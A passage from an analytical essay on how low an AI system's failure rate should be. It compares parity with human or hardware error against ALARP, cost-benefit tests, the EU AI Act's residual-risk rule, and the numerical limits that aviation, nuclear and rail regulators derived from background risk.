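Even if a language model met all four conditions, its developer would have to show that its error rate was near the hardware's. The pill-recognition models in the pharmacy example misjudge up to 2% of images, about 77 billion times the f that Gunn and colleagues calculated. That comparison is somewhat unfair because their f covers one bit of one program, and an AI model runs a vastly larger calculation. ByteDance's incident rate is a fairer comparison.

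Suppose a language model needs one GPU for a minute to answer a question, and that hardware fails as often in use as it did in training. At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, roughly one answer in 120 million would coincide with an incident. A faulty chip might spoil many answers before anyone noticed, so suppose that each incident spoils 1,000. Hardware would then spoil about one answer in 120,000.

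A model that got 1% of its answers wrong, an excellent result on much difficult work, would still fail more than 1,000 times as often as the hardware. Halving its error rate would cut total failures by almost half. The model would match the hardware's failure rate only if it made one mistake in 120,000 answers. The assumptions behind this estimate are crude, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand before hardware faults were a reason to stop improving the model.

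### Components that could reach the floor

The argument is more plausible for parts of an AI system whose chance of error has a mathematical bound. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's calculations, is a good candidate when the model stores its numbers as integers and the computer can do exact arithmetic. In a method devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, the computer checks whether C is the product of matrices A and B by picking a random list r of 0s and 1s and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists expose the mistake, so k independent checks miss it with probability at most 2^-k. After 42 checks, this bound equals Rabin's after 21, and the main remaining risk may be a fault in the hardware that runs the checks.

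*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a related tool, SProbe, which checks integer calculations exactly and can locate the chip and the value at fault. Unlike in checks on ordinary decimal arithmetic, rounding errors can't cause false alarms, but a fault in the checker still can. Checks like these establish only that the computer multiplied correctly, and a model can still name the wrong drug when all the multiplication is correct.

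A proven test can also guard against an unreliable model's errors. Suppose a language model proposes prime numbers for encryption keys and Rabin's test examines each one. The bound holds for every number, however the model chose it. With k checks and a hardware fault probability of f, a composite number passes with probability at most 4^-k × (1 − f) + f, even if most of the proposals are composite. On the computer that Gunn and colleagues described, the developer could reasonably stop at 25 or 30 checks. The bound wouldn't cover a model that skipped the test or leaked the key.

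### Wasted effort and acceptable risk

The formula supports the claim that pushing software errors far below f is wasted effort. It does not show that f is an acceptable failure rate, because it leaves out how much harm a failure does and what it would cost to prevent.

If a pharmacy's ageing server corrupts one pill check in 100, improving the software's error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the total only from about 1.1% to 1.01%. The pharmacy should replace the server rather than pay much for better software. Similarly, when Gunn and colleagues found that memory errors put the 2^-128 target out of reach, they called for stronger error correction and kept the target. Aviation regulators also set limits on equipment failures instead of accepting whatever rate the equipment has.

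The failure rate from hardware faults can also be lowered without much slowdown. The monitoring system that Lei and colleagues built slowed training by only 0.86%. Where such a fix is available, a developer who cites hardware faults as a reason to stop work on the software should have to explain why the hardware can't be improved.

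## The case for a stricter or independent limit

People may tolerate an error rate for decades without thinking it acceptable. If so, its persistence is weak evidence that a new system should be allowed to match it. Critics of parity add that a machine's errors may differ morally from a person's even when the two are equally common.

### Accepted and acceptable risk

Starr treated long-tolerated risks as evidence of what the public will accept. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1981) objected in their book *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between options, and that risk is only one feature of each. Someone who drives to work on a dangerous road has chosen the journey, perhaps because no bus goes there. Other risks persist because people don't know about them or have no power to change them. Few patients know how often their pharmacy fills prescriptions incorrectly, and a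 family living beside a main road rarely gets to set its speed limit. Fischhoff's later article, also called *Acceptable Risk*, lists several things that matter besides a risk's size, including whether people chose it and whether anyone compensates them for it.

Surveys support the distinction. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in South Korea and China how acceptable they found various yearly rates of road death. Half of the Koreans who judged human-driven cars would accept about one death per 100,000 people, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, half would accept about 0.2 per 100,000, while the World Health Organization estimated the actual rate at 18.8, roughly 90 times as high. An AI driver that only matched human drivers would therefore pose a risk that most of these people considered too high.

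Defenders of parity can reply that the survey answers are weak evidence of what risk people will accept, because respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to cut road deaths by 99%, and many of them presumably still travel by car. They can also make the counterfactual argument that even a slightly safer replacement saves lives, whether or not the old risk was acceptable.

The second reply is a good argument for admitting the AI system, but it doesn't show that the developer may stop improving it. Suppose a regulator can keep the human drivers, admit the AI system as it is, or admit it with a cheap repair that prevents half its crashes. Under parity, the regulator compares only the first two. On the view of Fischhoff and colleagues, the regulator should compare all three, and the third is clearly the best.

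### Responsibility, consent and who bears the risk

Critics say a machine's errors can be worse in ways the total doesn't show, even if it makes fewer of them. In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on the roads each year, of whom 80 are in cars and 20 are pedestrians or cyclists. Self-driving cars would halve total deaths to 50 and cut deaths in cars to 10, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would double to 40.

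**Responsibility.** When a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, a court can convict the driver. When software does it, the blame may be spread among programmers, managers and suppliers until nobody is held responsible. Many people care about this. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of patients wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. But lawmakers could make the car company liable for every death its software causes. The families of all 40 victims would then know whom to sue, though the extra 20 people would still have died. Responsibility is therefore mainly an argument for a liability rule, and it doesn't determine how low the failure limit should be.

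**Consent.** Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to self-driving cars. This counts against the new cars, but pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so the objection applies only to the 20 additional deaths and not to all 40. Pedestrians also may not see themselves as worse off. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did, though they might change their minds if they saw this city's figures.

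**Distribution.** A regulator could require parity for each group separately, which would keep the cars out until they killed no more than 20 people outside them. The case for this is weaker the more the groups overlap. If everyone in the city rode and walked equally often, the cars would halve each person's risk of dying. But children, and adults too poor to ride, would face twice their old risk so that others could be safer. A separate limit for each group would protect them, but 50 more people would die each year overall for as long as the cars stayed out.

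Suppose the company knows that the extra pedestrians die because its cameras work badly in the dark, and that a better sensor would fix this in six months. There is no comparable fix for human drivers' tiredness. Leaving the fault in place would be wrong even though total deaths had halved, because the company would be choosing to let people die from a cause it could remove. That wouldn't necessarily justify banning the cars in the meantime, since a six-month ban would save 10 pedestrians and cyclists but lead to 35 more deaths among people in cars. The defect is a clearer reason to require a repair by a deadline than to set a lower limit for entry.

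### What people demand from machines

Several experiments have tried to measure how much safer people want machines to be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some judged human-driven cars and the rest judged self-driving ones. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against its frequency, with one curve for each kind of car. For the same share of people to accept both, the death rate for self-driving cars had to be a fifth to a quarter of the rate for human drivers, a margin factor of k = 0.2 to 0.25.

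Nobody in this survey had to name a ratio, so the result doesn't come from people picking a round number. When Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the method with 549 South Koreans, the average ratio was 5.5 for deaths, 4.0 for injuries and 3.5 for crashes that only damaged property. In China the ratio for injuries was 2.4. People want the largest improvement where the harm is worst, so a single margin factor for all crashes would miss some of what they want.

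In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Their three studies had 4,566 participants in total. In the first, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This is a problem for RAND's early-release policy, which saves few lives if people won't ride in the cars. The median participant also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who considered themselves safer drivers demanded safer cars.

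In the third study, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. This lowered their self-ratings by 12 percentile points and made them less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Across both halves, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. Converting these percentiles into a margin factor would require knowing how crash rates vary from driver to driver.

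The best-known medical figures come from a much smaller survey, reported in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). A Copenhagen hospital had begun using an AI system to triage patients with knee osteoarthritis, and it misclassified the first one. At a morning conference, Lenskjold and colleagues asked radiology staff what error rate they would accept from people and from AI models on this task. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI, a margin factor of 0.6.

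Those averages come from 44 people, including secretaries and administrators. The researchers excluded a 45th, who would have accepted 30% error from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4% and shrink the gap by more than a quarter. Everyone answered the question about people before the one about AI. Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of these X-rays, and that the AI system did so on 13%. The staff's limit for AI would therefore have excluded a system about as accurate as the people already doing the work.

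Specialists in other fields also ask for more than parity. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of about 630 respondents wanted AI used for screening to beat the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI used to help with diagnosis. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a more recent survey, 30% of Australian dermatologists said an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Many of the dermatologists were setting a limit for a technology they knew little about, since 41% felt too inexperienced with AI to judge its current accuracy.

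*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026), a British study, found little sign of a double standard. The researchers asked 181 people, most of them with macular disease, to rank 13 ways of having their scans read. The options varied in who read the scan, how often the reader erred, how quickly the result came and whether a second reader checked it. The researchers calculated from the rankings that reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% mattered about 33 times as much to the average respondent as having a human first reader instead of an AI one. Respondents strongly wanted a second reader but hardly minded whether it was a person or a machine.

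These respondents were volunteers, and about half of those who started the survey didn't finish it. In many of the written comments, respondents asked for a human to make the final decision, so the average may hide strong preferences in both directions. Still, the result suggests that the demand for stricter limits on machines varies with the task and with how researchers ask the question.

### Bias or a reasonable response to uncertainty

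Shariff and colleagues attribute the gap to two biases. People overrate their own driving, and they dislike relying on algorithms even when the algorithms perform as well as people. The first bias is real, because most drivers can't be safer than the median driver. But it can't explain much of the gap if correcting it doesn't change how safe people require self-driving cars to be, and the researchers acknowledge that its causal effect may be weak.

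They also discuss an experiment on betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. That choice makes sense only if the harm the vaccine causes is at least 100 times as bad as going unprotected. A self-driving car sold as a safety device may provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

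A more sympathetic explanation is uncertainty. A passenger may doubt the claim that a self-driving car is as safe as the average driver, and has better reason to doubt such a claim about a new machine than about a licensed taxi driver. Liu, Wang and Vincent found some support for this when they told 292 Chinese students about either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the car, and in the statistical analysis, lower trust in its driving explained the difference, rather than fear or dread.

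How much doubt would justify the demands in the surveys? Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that the manufacturer's stated crash rate is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is x times higher. The expected crash rate is then

(0.9 + 0.1x) × the stated rate

To justify asking for a car 4.5 times as safe as a human driver, x would have to be 36, meaning a 10% chance that the car crashes 36 times as often as stated. That was hard to rule out for a car with almost no record on public roads, but it is very hard to believe of a fleet that has driven nearly 100 million miles and published its crashes. The staff in Copenhagen needed much less doubt to justify their margin of 0.6, only a 10% chance that the AI system errs about eight times as often as stated.

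If doubt explains most of the gap, the gap should shrink as good records accumulate, and a regulator can respond by asking for stronger evidence instead of a lower error rate. If the gap persists after people have seen the evidence, dislike of machines is the likelier explanation. Most of these surveys can't show which explanation is right because respondents had never used the systems in question. Experience can also make people less tolerant. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, British hospital staff expected to tolerate false alarms from a program that flags suspicious chest X-rays. After working with it, few found the number of false alarms acceptable.

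Some of the gap may also reflect a sensible view of how machines fail. Most of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* forgave a radiologist's missed cancer more readily than an AI system's because they felt that to err is human. Two gave a different reason, which was that a radiologist having a bad day misses a few cancers, while a fault in an AI system could affect everyone it screens. Adding a safety margin for such a fault isn't a bias, though how large it should be depends on how likely the fault is.

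### ALARP, cost-benefit analysis and fixed ceilings

A regulator who rejects parity needs another way to set the limit. The simplest is an absolute target, or fixed ceiling. Cost-benefit analysis instead asks the developer to keep adding safety measures as long as each one prevents more harm, in money terms, than it costs. ALARP works in a similar way but favours safety. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, explain, it excuses a developer only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test that English courts set out in a 1949 case about a coal mine. In symbols, the developer must adopt a measure whenever

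cost ≤ D × value of the harm prevented

Cost-benefit analysis sets D at 1, and ALARP sets it higher. Some regulators raise D as the risk grows.

Suppose a pharmacy chain fills ten million prescriptions a year, and its staff make four errors in every 10,000, or 4,000 in total. An AI system that fills the bottles would also make 4,000 errors, so it meets parity. Assume that the average error does $500 of harm and that the chain could add three safeguards, in this order:

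| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Errors prevented | Value of harm prevented | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph each bottle from a second angle | $200,000 | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Send doubtful bottles to a pharmacist | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 | 2 |
| Have a pharmacist recheck every bottle | $10,000,000 | 500 | $250,000 | 40 |

Parity requires none of these safeguards. Cost-benefit analysis requires the second photograph, which halves the errors to 2,000 a year. ALARP with D = 3 also requires the chain to send doubtful bottles to a pharmacist, which cuts the errors to 1,000. Because improvement is cheap here, ALARP is four times as strict as parity. A ceiling of one error in a million would allow only ten errors a year. The system would make 500 even with all three safeguards, so the ceiling would rule it out and the staff would continue to make 4,000 errors a year.

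ALARP can also be looser than parity. If the AI system made 6,000 errors and every repair were prohibitively expensive, it could still replace humans who make fewer errors under the cost test alone. For this reason, regulators usually combine ALARP with an upper limit that applies whatever the cost of improvement. Parity could serve as that limit, with ALARP requiring any affordable improvement below it.

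The method's results depend heavily on its inputs. If the chain valued an average error at $50 instead of $500, the second photograph would cost twice its benefit, and sending bottles to a pharmacist would cost 20 times its benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that commercial developers have an incentive to resolve such uncertainties in whatever way lowers their costs. Parity has its own measurement problems, but a regulator applying it doesn't have to put a price on a wrong bottle or rely on a company's estimate of the cost of a repair.

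### The EU AI Act's residual-risk test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a test of this general kind to high-risk systems. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the provider's safeguards are in place be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Lawyers disagree about whether that wording lets providers take cost into account.

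The dispute began with the European Commission's 2021 draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace that phrase to the EU's rules for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that equated the phrase with ALARP, and the revised European version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced risks enough. Some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule nobody can follow to the letter encourages companies to hide their reasoning, and they suggested ALARP as a compromise.

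For Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that "technically feasible" replace "possible". The final text kept "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably". A strict reader can therefore argue that a provider must make every improvement that engineers know how to make. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that the provision works like the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, so providers may stop when further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Article 9 doesn't use the phrase "grossly disproportionate", but it covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, which favours Teichmann's reading.

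The Act gives no number for an acceptable error rate. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. Providers must also take account of the "state of the art", which in practice may mean what leading companies already do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino distrust that benchmark. They point out that in 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take to keep up with OpenAI. A limit tied to industry practice could loosen as companies accept more risk to keep up with competitors.

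The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

If the pharmacy chain's system counted as high-risk, the strict reading would require all three safeguards, including the $10 million recheck, because all three are technically feasible. Teichmann's reading would require the first two. On either reading, the chain would break the law if it left out the $200,000 photograph, even if its system matched the human error rate.

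## How aviation, nuclear and rail regulators derived limits from background risk

The EU AI Act doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, but aviation, nuclear and rail regulators had to set numerical limits decades ago, and they usually started from a risk that people already lived with. They disagreed about which risk to start from and how much of it to allow. Some of their limits change with the background risk, while others have become fixed.

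### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Designers of large airliners must show that catastrophic failure conditions are "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of no more than 10^-9 per flight hour. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft that one or more faults can cause, such as the loss of all cockpit displays while flying in cloud. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would suffer a given catastrophic condition about once in 114,000 years.

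The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the number to Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that engineers call AC 25.1309-1B, describes how British officials arrived at it, starting in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours (10^-6).
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems (10^-7).
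3. The catastrophic failure conditions of a new aircraft's systems should therefore add up to no more than 10^-7 per hour.
4. Assuming at most 100 such conditions, each may occur at up to 10^-9 per hour.

In symbols,

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

The 10% was a rough estimate. The officials had found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, so they assumed there were 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as step 3 allows.

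The aviation magazine Vertical uses a different baseline, putting the accident rate in the 1970s at four per million hours. That makes the systems' share 4 × 10^-7, and Vertical explains the 10^-7 target as a deliberate improvement. The limit therefore began as parity in the FAA's account and as a margin factor of k = 0.25 in Vertical's. The FAA's account fits the dates better because the Concorde standard came first, but the figures are too rough to distinguish reliably between the two.

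The British officials combined the number with a fail-safe rule that no single fault could be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The FAA still applies this principle, and it warns manufacturers that a calculated probability of 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. It also restricts the number to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the failure of parts that wear out at a known rate. To guard against mistakes in design and software, manufacturers follow development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing.

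A vision model that mistakes a lit road for a runway will probably make the same mistake whenever it sees a similar road, so its failure is more like a design error than a worn valve. Someone who proposes 10^-9 for an AI system is therefore using a figure that aviation regulators don't apply to this kind of failure. It is also unclear whether anyone could test a system to that level.

The derivation also doesn't settle how to treat an AI pilot. Suppose pilots' errors caused half of the accidents in step 1, or 5 × 10^-7 per hour. A regulator that required the AI to match pilots would allow it the same rate. If the regulator instead classed the AI as an aircraft system, it would limit each of the AI's catastrophic failure conditions to 10^-9 per hour, which is 500 times stricter.

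### Automatic landing and the record of human pilots

*Vertical* credits automatic landing, which let airliners land in fog, with making probability central to aircraft certification in the early 1960s. Older rules prescribed details, such as a guard on every chain sprocket. They didn't suit a system whose safety depended on how its many parts worked together, so British authorities began to specify how safe the result had to be and left the design to the engineers.

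Researchers were also treating human landings as having a failure rate. Calvert, at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, reported in *Safety and Regularity in Landing* that pilots were reaching the limit of human ability and that every visual task has a certain failure rate. Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10^6 barrier*, cites a 1960 paper that Howard and Bishop wrote on how reliable automatic landing equipment needed to be. The paper was for a committee of the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness standards. Histories usually give the board's target as one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, compared with about one in a million for landings by pilots, which is a margin factor of k = 0.1.

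The board was slow to turn its target into formal rules. In *Autolanding and Safety*, Mayes noted that the board's requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts, because it was reluctant to devise arbitrary regulations for such a new operation. Mayes worked for the equipment maker Smiths Industries and had to design to those drafts.

The board used ordinary landings as its baseline. There was hardly any record of pilots landing in thick fog without the system, because they would usually divert or wait. The board could have estimated how often pilots would crash if they landed blind, but even a dangerous system might have crashed less often than that. Using ordinary landings protected passengers who would otherwise have stayed safely on the ground. An AI system that makes a new activity possible calls for the same caution.

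Rare use creates another loophole, which the FAA closed in its first guidance on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982). If an aircraft needs some equipment only in certain conditions, the manufacturer may not use the rarity of those conditions to lower the equipment's calculated failure rate. Suppose one landing in 100 takes place in fog, and the automatic landing system fails fatally in one foggy landing out of 100,000. Averaged over all landings, the rate is one in ten million, but everyone who lands in fog faces a risk 100 times higher. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI system only in emergencies should count its failures per emergency, not per patient admitted.

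### A fixed limit in a safer industry

By 2012 the newest jets had fewer than one fatal accident in ten million flights, according to an Airbus safety adviser quoted by FlightGlobal. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is fewer than 5 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per hour. The table repeats the Concorde calculation with this rate and with Vertical's figure for the 1970s.

| Accident rate used as the baseline | Rate per hour | Systems' share at 10% | Parity limit for each of 100 conditions |
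|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s, from the FAA's account | 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |
| 1970s, from Vertical's account | 4 × 10^-6 | 4 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Newest jets in 2012 | 5 × 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-11 |

Matching the newest jets would thus require a limit 20 times stricter than the official one. The old budget of 10^-7 for aircraft systems is now twice those jets' accident rate from all causes, including pilot error and weather.

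Regulators kept 10^-9 anyway, so a target that began as relative is now absolute. The FAA says the values haven't changed since Concorde because the safety that aircraft achieve in service remains acceptable. It also says the values don't represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. Airliners became much safer while the limit stayed the same, although a critic of parity might expect progress to stop once manufacturers had met it. Safety probably kept improving because regulators, manufacturers and airlines continued to respond to accidents by other means.

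The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying regulation after accidents and incidents exposed the danger of latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices when they happen. A backup valve might stay stuck for months, so that one more fault would bring down the aircraft. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA kept the 10^-9 limit but closed a gap in how designers met it. An AI system whose safety depends on a second program checking its output would need a similar rule, since the checker could stop working without anyone noticing.

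Vertical reports that Europe's regulator also planned to apply 10^-9 to catastrophic failures in electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, although these aircraft have no accident record. If such an aircraft had only 20 catastrophic failure conditions, its systems would have a total budget of 2 × 10^-8, a fifth of Concorde's, though nobody chose that stricter total by comparing air taxis with anything else.

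Even a limit that tracks the accident rate may let the number of accidents rise. When Howard wrote in 1992, the fatal accident rate for large jets had been nearly flat for more than 15 years, and the fleet was growing. If flying triples, the rate must fall by two thirds to keep the number of accidents steady. Extra trips can cancel the benefit of safer driverless cars in the same way.

### The American nuclear safety goals

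A reactor poses a different problem because it adds a new risk to its neighbours' lives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two general safety goals in 1986, after the debates described in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Nuclear plants should bring individuals no significant additional risk. They should also pose no more risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity, or a comparable one, without adding significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

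- For the average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, gives the background rates that the NRC has used:

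| Cause of death | Background risk per person per year | 0.1% limit | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-7 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer | 2 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-6 | 1 in 500,000 |

In a town of 10,000 people beside a plant, other accidents would kill about five people a year. A reactor at the limit would kill one person every 200 years on average.

The fraction is small because a reactor doesn't prevent any of the car crashes and falls in the baseline. A plant as dangerous as all other accidents combined would double its neighbours' risk of accidental death. The NRC chose 0.1% as low enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so 0.1% was a cautious judgment rather than a calculated threshold. Others had proposed looser limits. The Atomic Industrial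 Forum, an industry group, suggested an individual risk of 10^-5 a year, 20 times the NRC's figure for prompt deaths.

A nuclear reactor replaces other sources of electricity, and in 1980 the NRC's expert advisory committee tried to use that comparison. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The upper limit matched the lowest estimate for coal. Matching the highest would have allowed 20 times as many deaths. The NRC's 1986 policy kept the comparison with other power sources but set no numerical limit based on it.

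The NRC also had to decide whose risk to average. Its 1982 draft applied the cancer limit to everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version reduced the distance to 10 miles. Averaging over the larger area could have let low risks 40 miles away offset higher ones near the plant.

Deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers use substitutes such as the chance of damage to the reactor core, for which the benchmark is one in 10,000 per year of operation. A substitute may not match the original limit. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years. Its staff spent years trying to define "large", then concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the NRC's health objectives, and dropped the effort with the NRC's approval. An AI company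 that converts a limit on harm into a test score could likewise end up with a requirement much stricter or looser than the limit.

In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and that it would use its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. A sample of plants did better than the health objectives in those goals. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, uses nuclear power as one model for AI regulation. It says that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet the numerical goals for core damage and large releases, which contradicts the 1990 decision. The paper is right, though, that governments set the acceptable risk in the industries it covers, whereas AI developers have mostly governed themselves.

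### When the nuclear baseline moves

The 0.1% objectives are relative targets, so in principle the limits should change with American death rates. White shows that this would produce odd results. Accidental deaths rose from 5 × 10^-4 per person in 2016 to 6.8 × 10^-4 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses, so a literal reading would raise the limit on accidental deaths among people living near reactors by 36%. Over a longer period, cancer deaths fell from 2 × 10^-3 to 1.4 × 10^-3, which would tighten the cancer limit by 30%.

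The results also depend on where people live. Cancer death rates in 2022 were about 50% higher in Mississippi than in Utah, so a limit based on each state's own rate would allow a plant in Mississippi to cause about 50% more deaths per person. White avoids some of these problems by questioning whether overdoses belong among the accidents that people are "generally exposed" to and suggesting a range of baselines. The NRC has kept its old round numbers. AI regulators would have the same problem if they tied a limit to a hospital's current error rate, because the hospitals with the highest error rates would get the loosest limits.

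The NRC's staff later tried to turn the health objectives into a licensing requirement for new types of reactor. The Commissioners rejected this and told the staff to let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk. An executive order of May 2025 has since led to a much wider rewrite of the rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published that summer. By September the NRC had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In October the NRC issued a final rule that makes it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals of a reactor design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

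The 0.1% objectives are in a policy statement, not in those rules, so the rewrite doesn't by itself change them. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes a proposal to abandon the 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation. This may be a more important change for the wider dispute. The principle requires operators who already meet a dose limit to make further reasonable reductions. Without it, they could stop reducing exposure once they meet the limit.

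### French, German and EU rules for railways

A new train or signalling system usually replaces an older one that does the same job, so a parity rule suits railways. The French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no riskier overall than the existing one, so a rise in one hazard can be offset by a fall in another.

Suppose a city replaces the drivers on a metro line with an AI system. The line carries 200,000 regular passengers who each make 500 trips a year, or 100 million trips in all. The expected deaths are:

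| Cause | Deaths per year with drivers | Deaths per year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and derailments | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| People struck on the track | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Doors and platform edges | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The new line passes GAMAB because total deaths fall by 15%, even though three times as many people die at the doors. If a cheap door sensor would prevent most of those deaths, ALARP would give the operator a reason to fit one, but GAMAB alone would not.

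Germany's rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), ignores the old line. It starts from the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15 in rich countries, and takes their yearly risk of death as 2 × 10^-4. A new transport system must not add significantly to that. Engineers commonly assume that a person uses up to 20 technical systems and give each an equal share:

2 × 10^-4 ÷ 20 = 10^-5 deaths per person per year

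On the AI metro, a regular passenger's risk is 500 trips × 1.7 deaths ÷ 100 million trips, or 8.5 × 10^-6 a year, so the line also passes MEM. The two rules can give different results. If the old line had killed ten people a year and the new one killed eight, the new line would pass GAMAB, but its risk would be four times the MEM limit. If the old line had killed 0.5 people a year, the AI metro, with its 1.7 deaths, would fail GAMAB and still pass MEM.

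Like the aviation limit, MEM has become a fixed number. Children's death rates in much of western Europe have fallen to around half the original figure, but engineers still use 10^-5.

The EU's Regulation 402/2013 sets a common method for judging significant changes to railways. For each hazard, the company proposing the change can show that the risk is acceptable by one of three routes:

- following a recognised code of practice
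- comparing the system with a similar reference system
- estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a criterion.

The second route is a form of parity that restricts the choice of baseline. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the new system. A company therefore can't justify a new system by comparing it with an obsolete one that no regulator would now accept. This also means a company can't use this route to justify a replacement that is safer than an obsolete line still in service but less safe than a modern one.

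The company running the metro could use all three routes. It could follow a code of practice for the doors and compare the signalling with another driverless line. For the AI camera that looks for people on the track, it would have to estimate the risk explicitly. Many driverless metros run on closed tracks with doors along the platform edge, so they wouldn't be a fair comparison for a line with open platforms.

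For that route, the regulation uses a figure familiar from aviation, 10^-9 failures per operating hour. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below that figure. A 2015 amendment added a limit of 10^-7 for failures that typically endanger only a few people. Suppose an assessor applied 10^-7 to the camera, and a train met someone on the track once in every 1,000 operating hours. The camera could then miss only one person in 10,000. The limit doesn't depend on how often human drivers fail to see someone in time, so this route could set a far stricter standard for the AI than for the people it replaced.

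### One metro under five limits

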